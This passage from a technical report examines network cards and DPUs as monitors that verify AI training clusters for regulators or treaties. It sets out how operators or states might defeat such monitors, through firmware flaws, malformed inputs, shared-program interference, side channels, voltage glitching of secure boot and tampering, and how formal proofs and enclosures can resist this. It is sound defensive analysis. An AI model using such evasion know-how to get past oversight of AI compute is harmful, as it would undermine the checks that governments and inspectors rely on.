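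Strictly speaking, no real card is Turing complete, because its memory is finite. Someone could in principle check every state the card can be in, but a single megabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. That is too many to check individually, but a proof can cover many states at once. For example, it's possible to prove that adding one to a counter always gives the next number without trying every number.

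A device isn't easy to trust just because it can't be programmed. A circuit without loops or memory is not Turing complete, but it could contain a trigger that releases the key when a packet includes a certain 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 10²² years to try them all, so the verifier would have to examine the design to find the trigger.

### Who may supply programs, and what those programs can reach

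In Reda and colleagues' system, the server's software puts the program into the card's queue, and other machines can then trigger it. In an AI cluster, that software belongs to the operator. The verifier cannot forbid the operator from giving the card instructions, because every gradient transfer begins with a work request, which is an instruction to the card.

The card therefore has to keep the monitor's keys, counters and hashes in memory that no RDMA request can address. RDMA programs like those of Reda and colleagues edit queues in the server's memory, which the operator could already edit with the server's CPU. If the monitor's memory is separate, such a program gives the operator no direct way to change it. Anything the program sends still passes through the hashing circuits. If the monitor shares memory with the queues, a single write to the right address could alter the log.

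A monitor is harder to separate from the operator's software if it runs as just another application on a DPU. It would share an operating system with the operator's storage and security software, and whoever controlled that system could read or change the monitor. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA presents BlueField-4 as the trusted part of the platform, isolated from the host server, and demonstrated it overseeing the traffic of all the ConnectX-9 cards. But the cloud company controls the device, as with Amazon's Nitro cards, so a verifier inspecting that company would need a part of the DPU that the company cannot control.

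Reda and colleagues suggest some safeguards for their system. Access keys protect the queues that hold each client's program, limits on each queue's speed stop an endless loop from taking over the card, and completion records let the server detect programs that misbehave. The server controls all of these safeguards, so they would help the operator guard against outsiders but would not protect the verifier from the operator.

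### When input acts as a program

Carefully chosen data can sometimes make a device behave as though it were running new code, even if nobody can load any. Suppose a message to the card is labeled as 4,000 bytes long but contains only 100. A program that copies 4,000 bytes into its reply without checking the message's real length would include 3,900 bytes of whatever was next in memory, possibly the key. A similar mistake when writing to memory could overwrite an address that the program uses later, letting the sender choose where the program writes next.

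The security researcher Thomas Dullien made this idea precise. He distinguished the simple machine a designer has in mind from the real computer that simulates it, which has far more possible states. A flaw can put the computer into a state that matches nothing in the design. The computer keeps running its normal instructions from there, so each further input moves it to another unintended state. The inputs then act as a program for what Dullien calls a "weird machine".

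Dullien also compared two versions of a small program for storing secrets, which were meant to behave identically but stored their data differently. The attacker could flip one bit of memory. Dullien found a way to exploit the version that used linked lists, where each entry contains the address of the next, and proved that the version that used a plain table was secure against the same attacker.

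One remedy is "language-theoretic security", an approach to designing software. It treats the valid inputs to a program as a language, keeps that language as simple as possible, and has the program check each complete message before acting on any of it. For example, a logging card could accept only 64-byte commands with every field in a fixed place. The commands would then have no length field for an attacker to falsify.

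The traffic is harder to simplify. The card can hash the contents of a packet without interpreting them, but it has to read the header to put packets in order and recognise repeats. NVIDIA advertises that BlueField-4 lets customers define new packet formats. This is useful in a cloud, but it gives a verifier more code to examine and more kinds of input to consider.

### Restricting what the card can do

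Designers can limit a card's programmability in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they interfere with later updates:

| Restriction | What it rules out | Effect on updates | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off features | Known ways to build programs | New firmware could switch them back on | Depends on the feature |
| Limiting the number of steps | Endless loops and long searches | New programs must fit the limit | Small for short tasks |
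| Checking programs before loading | Programs that the checker cannot show to be safe | Possible without new hardware | Little while running |
| Using fixed circuits | All programs from outside | A new design needs a new chip | Fast but unable to adapt |

Switching off features is the quickest option for existing cards. A manufacturer could turn off the ENABLE operation, or stop RDMA requests from editing the queue. Disabling programmable congestion control might slow training much more. Burstein compared the time per training step on NVIDIA's equipment with that on ordinary RDMA cards and switches. With one other job on the network, a step took 24% longer on the ordinary equipment, and with two it took 66% longer. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and part of the difference comes from the switches. Even so, if disabling congestion control caused only a small part of that slowdown, it could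 exceed the 5% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation.

The number of steps can be limited with almost no loss of performance. When Reda and colleagues wrote out every round of a loop in advance, the card completed about 700,000 rounds per second, compared with 300,000 when the loop repeated itself. The written-out version could not run indefinitely by itself, because the CPU had to supply new requests when the list ran out. But a short program can still do harm, since changing one hash takes very few steps.

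The best-known example of checking programs in advance is eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system. Before running a program, Linux checks that it will finish and will access only the memory it is allowed to. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless programs because the checker cannot confirm that they are safe. Ramhorst and colleagues mention hXDP, an FPGA card that runs eBPF programs but handles only 40 gigabits per second, a twentieth of the speed of a ConnectX-9.

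A verifier would need to trust the checker as well as the card. The checker also tests only for the properties its designers chose. A program that skips every tenth block would ruin the log, but it would pass if it finished on time and stayed within its own memory.

P4, a language for processing packets, restricts programs further. A P4 program mainly compares parts of a packet with entries in a table and carries out the matching action. This works well for enforcing rules about which machines may exchange data. Ramhorst and colleagues consider P4 less suitable for complex computation, so a monitor would probably need separate circuits for hashing.

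Fixed circuits can't run outside programs, but their flaws are also hard to correct. Ramhorst and colleagues report that common RDMA cards have one congestion-control method, DCQCN, built into their hardware, and that it performs poorly with modern traffic. Customers cannot easily replace it.

A fixed circuit can still have adjustable settings, such as the size of a block or a bandwidth limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a setting within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole program. The parties could then adapt the monitor to a faster network without renegotiating what it does.

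A designer could also combine the approaches by placing a fixed logging circuit between an ordinary programmable card and the cable. The card could use any congestion control method, and everything it sent would still pass through the logger. But the operator would have to commit to any encryption keys the card used. The more ambitious checks that Petrie and Aarne want, such as redoing some of the accelerator's calculations, would need a separate processor that could read the logger's records but not change them.

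## What a security analysis of the network card must cover

A fixed logging circuit between the card and the cable helps only if the operator has no other way to change the log, such as stealing the circuit's key or installing different firmware. A security analysis involves finding and testing these other ways and estimating what each would cost the operator. Ordinary network security is only a partial guide because it is designed to protect a machine's owner.

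The owner normally installs updates, controls the administrator accounts and investigates alarms, but here the owner is the suspect. The owner also has the card in its own building, chooses all the software on the server, and can buy identical cards and practise attacks on them for as long as it likes.

*What if you can't trust your network card?* describes a detector for hijacked network cards that Duflot, Perez and Morin built in 2011 at the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The detector runs in the server's operating system and follows the card's processor step by step. It raises an alarm if, for example, the processor starts running code from memory meant for data. The method assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, but an operator who wanted to hijack its own card could switch the detector off.

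Public ratings of security flaws have a similar bias. Each flaw gets an identifier in a public catalogue, called a CVE number, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. The score is lower if an attacker needs administrator rights, because few outsiders have them, but the operator of an AI cluster already does. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes such a flaw in the management interface of NVIDIA's BlueField and ConnectX cards, which could let someone with high privileges run code of their choice.

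The analysis must also cover threats to the operator. A flaw that lets the verifier or the manufacturer copy traffic is as serious for the operator as a false log is for the verifier.

### Who might attack the card

Petrie and Aarne describe four situations in which someone might attack monitoring hardware. The last column of the table applies them to a network card.

| Purpose of the card | Likely attacker | Must the attacker stay hidden? | Resources | What one break could yield |
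|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI company | Yes | A few trusted employees | A hidden link between two clusters |
| Checking a treaty | State | Yes | Hundreds of specialists | False records from every card with the same planted flaw |
| Enforcing a treaty | State | Not if it breaks the treaty openly | Thousands of specialists | A method for removing the limits from all its cards |
| Protecting the developer's models | Outside thief or rogue employee | Usually, until the theft is complete | From one insider to a foreign intelligence service | A copy of a valuable model |

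Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to involve few people, because each one might inform the authorities. But Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which they cite as an example, involved dozens of employees, so an analysis that assumes only a handful of conspirators may be too optimistic.

A company might need to modify very few cards. Suppose it alters two of the 1,152 cards in the earlier example so that they secretly carry averaged gradients to a second cluster. If inspectors examine 100 cards at random and recognise any altered card they examine, they have about a 17% chance of finding at least one of the two. The company could also report both cards as lost.

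Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state that helped design the card could plant weaknesses that look like ordinary engineering, such as a protective enclosure that one type of laser can defeat. They consider such flaws very hard to rule out. An assessment therefore has to record who designed each part as well as how the part behaves.

A state that breaks a treaty openly does not have to hide its work on the monitors. If a technician needs two hours to disable the monitor on one card, 100,000 cards would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 person-years. A company could hardly hide that much work, but a state working openly with 1,000 technicians could finish in five weeks. If one card in ten broke, the state would still have 90,000. If it could exploit a firmware flaw over the network, it would not need the technicians.

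The state might not have to attack the network cards, because it could replace them with ordinary ones unless the accelerators are designed not to run without the monitor. Swapping the cards would defeat enforcement, but verification can still work if inspectors notice that the monitoring cards are missing.

Petrie and Aarne also consider sabotage through the monitor. A rival could plant a function that disables accelerators on a signal, or one that slows AI development by introducing occasional errors. They compare the second to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

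Stealing the model may take only one compromised device, whereas evading a limit on computing may take thousands or millions. A card could therefore be secure enough to measure a cluster's activity but not to guard the model.

Petrie and Aarne argue that the system does not need to withstand every attack, as long as most actors would lose more than they gain by cheating. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made violations less worthwhile without perfect verification. This is a poor precedent, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of it. The principle is still useful if testers estimate how many people, how much time and how many ruined cards each attack would take.

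### Six boundaries to test

An attacker has to cross a boundary between something they control and something the monitor depends on. The table lists six of these boundaries, with a property that must hold at each and a test that could show it fails.

| Boundary | Property that must hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Host to card | No command from the server can change the monitor's code, records or keys | Send large numbers of valid and malformed commands, then compare the monitor's memory with an earlier copy |
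| Network to card | No packet can change them either, and heavy traffic cannot make the monitor lose records | Send malformed packets, then small packets at full speed, and compare the log with an independent count |
| One program to another | Other programs on the card cannot read, alter or delay the monitor | Run a hostile program beside the monitor and look for leaks, changes and missing records |
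| Management interface | Administrators cannot reach the monitor, even when the server is off | Find every management function, including disabled ones, and try it at every level of access |
| Firmware update | The card starts only approved versions and refuses outdated ones | Offer it unsigned, altered and old versions, and interrupt its power during an update |
| Stored keys | The monitor's key never leaves the card and signs only the monitor's reports | Ask the card to sign other data, and have a laboratory try to extract keys from several cards |

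Passing these tests does not prove that a property holds, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A failure is more informative, and researchers and manufacturers have documented failures at most of these boundaries.

### Commands from the server and packets from the network

A network card can appear to the server as several cards, called virtual functions, so that a cloud company can give each customer its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the command interface of ConnectX and BlueField cards. A user with access to one virtual function could make the card write outside the intended area of its memory, which might let them run code on it. The flaw has a severity score of 9. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) lists a second flaw with the same description and score.

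The two flaws breach the boundary between host and card, and possibly the one between users of the same card. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) lists affected versions for cards as old as the ConnectX-4, and the first safe version for each product. The entry does not specify which parts of the card an attacker's code could reach. A monitor that shared memory with the flawed firmware would be at risk, while a separate logging circuit might be unaffected.

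The notices appeared on 1 July 2026, and the main series of firmware is safe from version 46.3008 onward. NVIDIA lists version 47.1026 among its October 2025 releases, so if version numbers run in order, a corrected version was available at least eight months before the notices. During that time, a verifier who relied on public notices would have had no reason to distrust cards running older versions.

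NVIDIA fixed another serious flaw on 28 July 2026, in the BlueField-3's Virtio-Net software, which makes the card look like a standard virtual network device. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that an attacker could write data of their choice to unintended places in memory, and gives it a score of 9 as well. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) confirms the date of the patches.

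Attacks can also come from the network. *Can you still trust your network card?* (Duflot, Perez and colleagues, 2010) reported a memory error in the remote-administration firmware of some Broadcom cards. Few cards supported remote administration, and fewer had it turned on, but where it was on, an outsider could take control of the card's processor without logging in. The attacker could then read and alter all the server's traffic, replace the card's firmware and reach the server's main memory. The researchers demonstrated this on real equipment, and the manufacturers issued a patch.

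One error had such wide effects partly because the card had little internal protection. Duflot and colleagues explained a year later that card firmware usually ran as a single program, with its code and data in one memory and without the barriers of an ordinary operating system. Newer cards have more protection, but a tester still has to check whether that protection covers the monitor.

Ordinary network testing was not enough to find the cause, so the researchers wrote their own debugger, a tool for following a processor's work step by step, using specifications available to open-source developers. For their later detector, they had to work out what different areas of the card's memory were for by observing ordinary downloads and remote logins. Testers with access to the manufacturer's documents could spend that time looking for flaws.

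RDMA needs separate tests. Each request carries a short access key that the card checks before reading or writing memory. In ordinary unencrypted RDMA, the operator can read these keys from the packets because it owns the network. Testers should therefore confirm that no RDMA request can access the monitor's memory, whatever key it carries.

### Programs that share a card

*SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence about the risks of programs sharing a card. It reports tests on two commercial SmartNICs. The tests on Marvell's LiquidIO used a mode that gives every program access to all of the card's memory. In one test, a program corrupted another's packets, and in a second, a program stole the rules that another used to search traffic for threats. On Netronome's Agilio, a program overloaded the card's internal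 connections until the card crashed and needed a power cycle.

For a monitor, these failures would mean false records, leaked secrets and missing records respectively. Other SmartNICs may not have the same flaws. LiquidIO has a stricter mode that prevents programs from directly accessing all of the memory, but a faulty or malicious operating system on the card could still interfere with those programs.

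Zhou and colleagues did not have a BlueField card and only analysed its design. They judged that it had the best isolation of any commercial SmartNIC they knew of. It uses Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between a normal world and a secure world that programs in the normal world cannot read. But a program in the secure world is not protected from the operating system there, so a verifier would need to know who controls that system. The design also doesn't prevent leaks through shared hardware, such as the connection to memory.

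The analysis must cover side channels, which leak information indirectly. For example, a program that cannot read the monitor's data may still learn something from small delays when the monitor is busy. Petrie and Aarne encountered this problem in a scheme that authenticates only a random sample of packets. If the encryption circuit ran only for those packets, its activity could reveal which ones the card was going to check, so they suggest keeping the circuit running all the time.

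An operator's program that shares the card with the monitor could also slow the monitor enough to make it miss records, without touching its memory. Khalilov, Chrapek and colleagues found that existing SmartNICs that process packets as they pass do not reliably divide computing power and data connections among their users. The running times of programs on these cards are also unpredictable. Ordinary networking and RDMA need separate tests here too, because Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that cloud platforms for running small programs on demand isolate ordinary network traffic well but largely overlook RDMA.

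Zhou and colleagues' proposed solution, S-NIC, gives each program its own processor cores, memory and cache, and a reserved share of the card's internal connections. The hardware stops even the card's own operating system from reading or changing a running program. The operating system still loads the program, but the hardware hashes the code and the rules for which packets the program receives, so an outsider can check both.

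S-NIC is close to what a verifier needs, because Zhou and colleagues treat the data centre's operator as a possible attacker. In simulations, it reduced the programs' throughput by less than 1.7%. It increased the chip's area by up to 8.89% and its power use by up to 11.45%. The lost throughput is within the 1–2% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would ordinarily tolerate, though the larger chip and higher power use would add to that cost.

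S-NIC would not fully protect a monitor, however. The card's operating system can still end any program, and the hardware then erases that program's memory. An operator could use this to destroy records the monitor had not yet sent, so the monitor would have to send its numbered reports often. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the hardware has no bugs and resists physical attack, and a verifier would have to check both assumptions.

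### Management, updates and keys

Management functions have to work when a server has crashed or is switched off, so they often run outside the control of its main operating system. Turning them off may not remove the danger. Duflot and colleagues examined Dell machines whose network card reported having no remote-control functions. The card's processor was still connected to the parts of the computer that could carry them out, and hijacked firmware could restore the functions. A tester therefore has to examine the connections as well as the settings.

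Security fixes can be slow to reach customers. The management flaw in BlueField and ConnectX cards mentioned above was publicly listed on 22 October 2025. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) first offered updates for affected ConnectX cards in its servers on 3 March 2026, 132 days later. Dell refers customers to NVIDIA for the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 updates.

An earlier BlueField flaw took even longer. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* described it as the most dangerous in a group of flaws, and reported that NVIDIA had patches available and that there were no known attacks. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned about the same group on 3 September 2025, and Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) followed on 26 February 2026. Customers could have gotten the patches directly from NVIDIA, but an operator who wanted to keep a vulnerable version would have had a plausible excuse for the delay.

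An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the card also needs rollback protection, which stores the lowest acceptable version number in secure memory and refuses anything older. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the card could require a regularly renewed licence that states this minimum, so that operators have to install new versions. With three-month licences, an operator could still delay a fix for up to three months.

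Some parties may want a basic fallback version that nobody can revoke, so that a rival cannot shut down their accelerators completely. Petrie and Aarne warn that if this version had a flaw, nobody could fix it without the operator's cooperation. Testers should therefore examine it at least as carefully as the normal version.

A stolen signing key does the most damage if many cards share it. In the remote-administration system that Duflot and colleagues studied, all the machines might share one secret key. If the monitoring cards also shared a key, extracting it once would let the operator forge reports from all 1,152 cards. If each card had its own key, the operator would have to repeat the extraction for every card it wanted to impersonate.

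The parties also have to protect the signing keys used to approve updates. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature easily proves that somebody approved an update, but proving that nobody secretly approved another is much harder. This would probably require evidence from every device that holds a copy of the signing key. The analysis therefore has to cover the office where officials keep these keys, as well as the cards.

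### A byte counter compared with a DPU

How much the analysis must check depends heavily on what the monitor does. One design is a small device between an ordinary network card and the cable. It counts the bytes passing in each direction and signs the two totals and a serial number once an hour. Another is a monitoring service that runs on a DPU alongside the operator's other programs.

| What the verifier has to trust | Byte counter | Monitoring service on a DPU |
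|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Two network connections and one output for reports | Network ports, the connection to the server, virtual devices, management port and update system |
| Hardware | Counting circuits, clock, key storage and signing circuit | Networking chip, CPU, memory, encryption circuits and management controller |
| Code | None, or a short fixed program for signing | Start-up code, secure-world software, Linux, drivers, networking firmware, management firmware, NVIDIA's libraries and the service itself |
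| Separation from other users | Nobody else runs programs on it | Barriers between the monitor and the operator's programs |
| Corrections | Replacement of the device | Software updates, and the people who approve them |

Even the counter can be wrong. At 100 gigabytes per second, a 32-bit counter returns to zero about 23 times per second, so an hourly total would be meaningless. A 64-bit counter would last nearly six years. Testers could check the counter by starting it just below its limit, sending a known amount of traffic, and comparing the result with an independent meter.

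The operator can also calculate how much information a malicious counter could leak through its reports. If the device sends 24 reports a day of 200 bytes each, it sends 4.8 kilobytes a day. Even if every bit were stolen data, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 80,000 years. The operator can rely on this limit only after confirming that the device has no other output, such as a hidden radio or a way to add data to the traffic it passes on.

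Nobody can calculate such a simple limit for the DPU, because its ordinary work includes sending large amounts of data. It also has far more code than the counter. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of source code, though any one device uses only part of it. All the flaws from 2025 and 2026 described above were in products or interfaces that the counter does not have. If an attacker took over the ordinary network card behind the counter, the counter would still count whatever the card sent.

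Monitoring software can also have security flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists 2025 fixes for two packages of collectx, NVIDIA's software for collecting readings from network equipment. NVIDIA's July 2026 updates also covered DCGM Exporter, which reports readings from accelerators, according to TZ-CERT's *TZCERT-SU-26-3665 (NVIDIA Security Update)* (2026), a notice from Tanzania's computer emergency team.

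The counter reports very little. It cannot identify the machines that exchanged data or commit the operator to what the data contained. It could help check the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, because a total above 3.6 gigabytes in an hour would show that the average rate had exceeded the limit. But its reading would not show whether the cause was a training run or an operator loading a new model. A DPU could collect much better evidence, but the verifier would need to be able to trust it.

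An intermediate design might add only a few functions to the counter. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built a network card around a minimal security core and checked it with formal verification, or mathematical proof. Their design does not depend on the server's CPU type. Designers should add an entry to the list of things the verifier has to trust for each function they add, such as hashing or checking a partner's identity.

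### What an assessment should publish

Both parties need to know what the testers examined. The published scope should name the model and revision of the card, every firmware version, and the settings in use. The settings matter because a card can have more than one mode, as LiquidIO does, and a result for its stricter mode would be weak evidence about the other. The scope should also list the routes the testers left out, such as NVLink or the front-end cards.

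The analysis needs to state its assumptions specifically enough for somebody to challenge them. "The hardware is secure" is too vague. The analysis might instead assume that an attacker has 50 specialists, two years and 200 spare cards, that no more than two of the five parties approving updates will conspire, and that inspectors can visit at a day's notice. A reader could then see whether the results apply to a company, a state acting secretly, or a state that has left the treaty.

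Neither the manufacturer nor the operator should choose all the testers. Each party to an agreement could appoint its own team, give it the design documents and source code, and let it pick cards at random from those in use. The teams should publish how long they worked and which attacks failed, because finding no flaws means little if the testers looked for only a week. Petrie and Aarne recommend such outside attack tests of the processor, the enclosure and the software that checks the rules. They also call for common standards for assessing equipment from different suppliers.

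The report should describe each remaining weakness, what an attacker would need to exploit it, how many cards it affects, and whether a fix exists. It does not have to include instructions for carrying out an attack. When Duflot and colleagues presented the Broadcom flaw, they withheld the packets and tools used in their demonstration and worked with the manufacturers on a patch. Monitoring cards would also need a rule for whether the verifier should keep accepting their reports until a fix is ready.

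Finally, the parties should agree in advance which events require a new assessment. These should include a new chip revision, a change to the monitor's code, and the discovery of a flaw in something the monitor depends on. A DPU could need reassessment often. NVIDIA's long-term firmware series, meant to be its stable option, had releases in October 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. Petrie and Aarne estimate that analysing existing network cards for use as monitors would take 2 to 4 person-years. A team of ten would need about two and a half to five months, so NVIDIA might release another version before they finished.

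## Verifying the monitoring logic and the chip it runs on

Testers can find flaws in a monitoring card, but they can never show that none remain. Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of flaw if the design is small enough. But a manufacturer that calls its card "verified" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Suppose the parties agree on a card that hashes traffic in 1-megabyte blocks. Its specification, the exact description of what the card must do, requires it to hash every complete block. An operator could send 140 gigabytes of gradients over about 140,000 connections, closing each one after 999,999 bytes so that no block is ever complete. The card would miss the whole transfer even if it followed the specification perfectly.

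If the parties correct the specification, the code may still contain a mistake, the operator may load different code, or the factory may alter the chip. Each of these needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes the right behaviour | Review by both parties, and proofs that the rules have the intended consequences | A way of cheating that nobody considered |
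| The code meets the specification | Formal verification of the code, and testing | Errors in the design tools, or hardware that differs from the mathematical model |
| The device runs that code | Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation | A stolen key, or approved code with a flaw |
| The chip matches its design | Supervised manufacture, scans of sample chips and protective enclosures | An altered chip outside the sample, or a change that the scan cannot show |

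### A small core on a network card

The closest working example of a small, provable core on a network card is TNIC. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) designed it for services that run on many rented cloud machines, some of which may malfunction or be controlled by an attacker. The card guarantees "non-equivocation", so a machine cannot send conflicting messages to different parties, and "transferable authentication", so a recipient can pass a message on and the next recipient can still confirm which machine originally sent it. With both guarantees, a service needs three machines instead of four to keep working when one is faulty or compromised.

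A verifier could use the same guarantees. An operator would be unable to show a regulator one version of a log and a foreign inspector another, and either the regulator or the inspector could prove to a third party which card had produced a record.

The guarantees come from a circuit called the attestation kernel, which sits between the server's memory and the card's RDMA circuits. It stores a secret key and two counters for each connection, and works as follows:

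1. When the server sends a message, the kernel gives it the next number from the connection's counter.
2. The kernel uses the secret key to calculate a 64-byte code from the message, the number and the card's identifier.
3. The card sends all of this to the receiving card, which has the same key.
4. The receiving card recalculates the code and checks that the number is the one it expects next.
5. It delivers the message only if both checks succeed.

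A sender could tell two parties different things only by giving two messages the same number, which the counter prevents. Receivers can also use the numbers to detect missing and repeated messages.

The key that checks a message can also forge one, as with AES-GCM's tags, so it must never leave the cards. TNIC can instead add a digital signature that outsiders can check, which a verifier would need.

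Giantsidi and colleagues built TNIC on an FPGA card with a 100-gigabit connection. The attestation kernel uses 2.6% of the FPGA's logic and has 2,114 lines of hardware code. They compare that line count with about 2.3 million for a system that runs the application and Linux inside a protected area of an ordinary processor. Their count excludes the program that starts the card and the tools that turn the code into circuits, which also have to work correctly.

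### What the Tamarin proof established

Giantsidi and colleagues checked TNIC with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. The user describes the protocol as a set of rules, including rules for what an attacker can do, and states the properties that should hold. A completed proof means that no sequence of steps in this model, of any length, can violate those properties.

The model covered start-up, attestation, and the sending and receiving of messages. Its attacker could read, delete and modify everything on the network.

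| Proven property | Steps in the proof |
|---|---|
| After a successful attestation, the card is in the expected state and has the right configuration | 5,540 |
| Every message that a card accepts came from a genuine card | 31,795 |
| A card never accepts a message if an earlier one is missing | 4 |
| A card accepts messages in the order in which the other card sent them | 5,447 |
| A card never accepts the same message twice | 10,850 |

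Giantsidi and colleagues also proved that session keys stay secret even if an attacker later extracts the card's permanent key.

These results show that the protocol has the intended consequences, which mainly supports the claim that the specification describes the right behaviour. They don't show that the 2,114 lines of code implement it correctly. For example, a counter in a mathematical model can rise forever, but a real one with too few bits returns to zero, like the 32-bit byte counter described earlier. The card could then reuse old numbers even though the proof about the model is still valid.

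The model also treats the cryptography as perfect, so it does not cover side channels. The proof that accepted messages are genuine assumes that nobody has broken into the hardware. Giantsidi and colleagues trust the manufacturer, the supply chain, and the company that turns the design into circuits. A cloud customer may also trust them, but rival states would probably dispute every one of these assumptions.

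Giantsidi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the server can also change data on its way to the card. On an AI cluster, a valid code would therefore show what the card sent, but not whether the accelerator had calculated that data.

### How fast TNIC is

TNIC took 23 microseconds on average to calculate the code for a small message, including 16 to move the data between server and card. The same job took at least twice as long in the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. But TNIC's delays were 3 to 20 times as long as those of an unprotected RDMA card. They grew with message size because TNIC cannot split the calculation of one code among parallel circuits.

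Giantsidi and colleagues built four services that use the card. They did not have enough FPGA cards to test the services, so they used ordinary network equipment and added TNIC's delays in software. One service, a log that the server can only add to, accepted 158,000 records per second, which would be enough for the 100,000 block hashes per second that an 800-gigabit card produces in the earlier example.

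The figure may be optimistic, because it works out to about 6 microseconds per record, which appears to leave out the time for moving data to the card. At 23 microseconds per record, one kernel could handle only about 43,000 records per second. A monitoring card could avoid the problem by signing one root hash per second, but it would still have to hash the traffic at eight times the speed of TNIC's connection.

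In another of the services, which resembles an inspection, other machines audit a machine's messages by repeating its work and comparing the results. This auditing made the service take about a third longer. It also requires software that always produces the same output from the same input, so repeating AI training would run into the problem Shavit described with small hardware variations.

Each connection needs its own copy of the attestation kernel, and one FPGA has room for 32. That would be enough for a ring, where each card has only two partners, but not for a cluster in which any of the 1,152 cards may contact any other.

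### Proving the code and isolating its memory

Proving that code meets its specification takes a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including building the tools. TNIC's kernel is much smaller, though hardware code needs different methods. Nobody could do the same for all of Linux, which a DPU normally runs.

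Chipmakers already verify some small parts of their products. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on the small processors inside NVIDIA's accelerators appears to have been formally verified.

Trusting a monitor that shares a card with other circuits also requires proof that those circuits cannot reach its memory. In 2019, Jonas Haglund and Roberto Guanciale proved a property of this kind for the network controller of a small embedded computer. The controller reads and writes main memory by itself, following instructions that the operating system prepares. Haglund and Guanciale added a program that checks every change to these instructions and rejects any that would let the controller access forbidden memory.

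They then described the controller mathematically and used HOL4, a program that checks proofs, to prove an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every operation. This invariant guaranteed that the controller would use only permitted addresses.

The same method could stop RDMA requests from reaching a monitor's keys and records. But Reda and colleagues showed that one RDMA request can edit another that is already waiting in the queue, so the card would have to check each address when it uses it, not only when software submits the request. A proof would also miss any command that the real card accepts but the mathematical description leaves out.

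### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks. The chip first runs a short program that the factory fixed permanently in its circuits. This program checks the signature on the next one before running it, and that program checks the one after it. To prevent a return to older software, the chip can record the lowest acceptable version number by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore.

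An operator can attack the chain physically. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, in which an attacker replaces the firmware and then briefly disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks its signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly succeed. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results.

TNIC's start-up shows how attestation works. The manufacturer puts a permanent secret key into each card. When the card starts, it hashes its control program, creates a new pair of keys for it, and signs the hash and the new public key with the permanent key. The supplier of the circuit design then sends a random number, which the control program signs to show its answer is new. If everything matches, the supplier sends the design and secret keys over an encrypted connection.

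All of this depends on trusting the manufacturer. A manufacturer that kept copies of the cards' keys could produce a convincing attestation for a card that did not exist. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) criticizes the protected areas in current processors for the same dependence on the manufacturer, and adds that they are not secure against physical attack.

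Attestation identifies the firmware but does not show that it is free of flaws. Before NVIDIA corrected the serious ConnectX flaws that became public in July 2026, a card running the flawed firmware could have correctly reported its version and passed attestation. To judge the firmware, the parties must know which source code it came from. They can each compile the published code and check that they get the same file, byte for byte. This check, called a reproducible build, works only if the tools always produce the same output from the same code.

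Two open-source projects could provide parts for a monitoring card. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a design for a small security chip that stores keys and checks start-up code. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a block that designers can build into a larger chip to identify its firmware. Both sides could study this logic without signing a nondisclosure agreement. But the published designs do not include everything in a finished chip, because factories usually keep the details of their basic circuits and memory secret. A dishonest factory could also depart from the design.

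### Protecting the chip after it leaves the factory

An operator that can open a card may be able to change its circuits or read its keys. An enclosure can either reveal such tampering or respond to it.

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to leave traces that an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They concede people have found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but think defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide.

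A tamper-responsive enclosure responds immediately to tampering. A fine mesh of conductors runs through its walls, and a sensor measures the mesh's electrical properties. If a drill breaks the mesh, the readings change and the device erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensor working when the power is off.

The device can also calculate its key from the properties of the mesh. Breaking the mesh then destroys the key, even without a battery. Because the calculation may take seconds, Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors to catch an attack on a running device.

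For a card that only keeps records, erasing the signing key is enough of a response to tampering, because the card can then produce no more valid reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest a regular "all OK" signal, so that the verifier knows when to investigate. To enforce a limit on future training, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can remove the monitor. Petrie and Aarne's options include a damaging voltage surge and a small amount of material that burns hot enough to destroy the chip.

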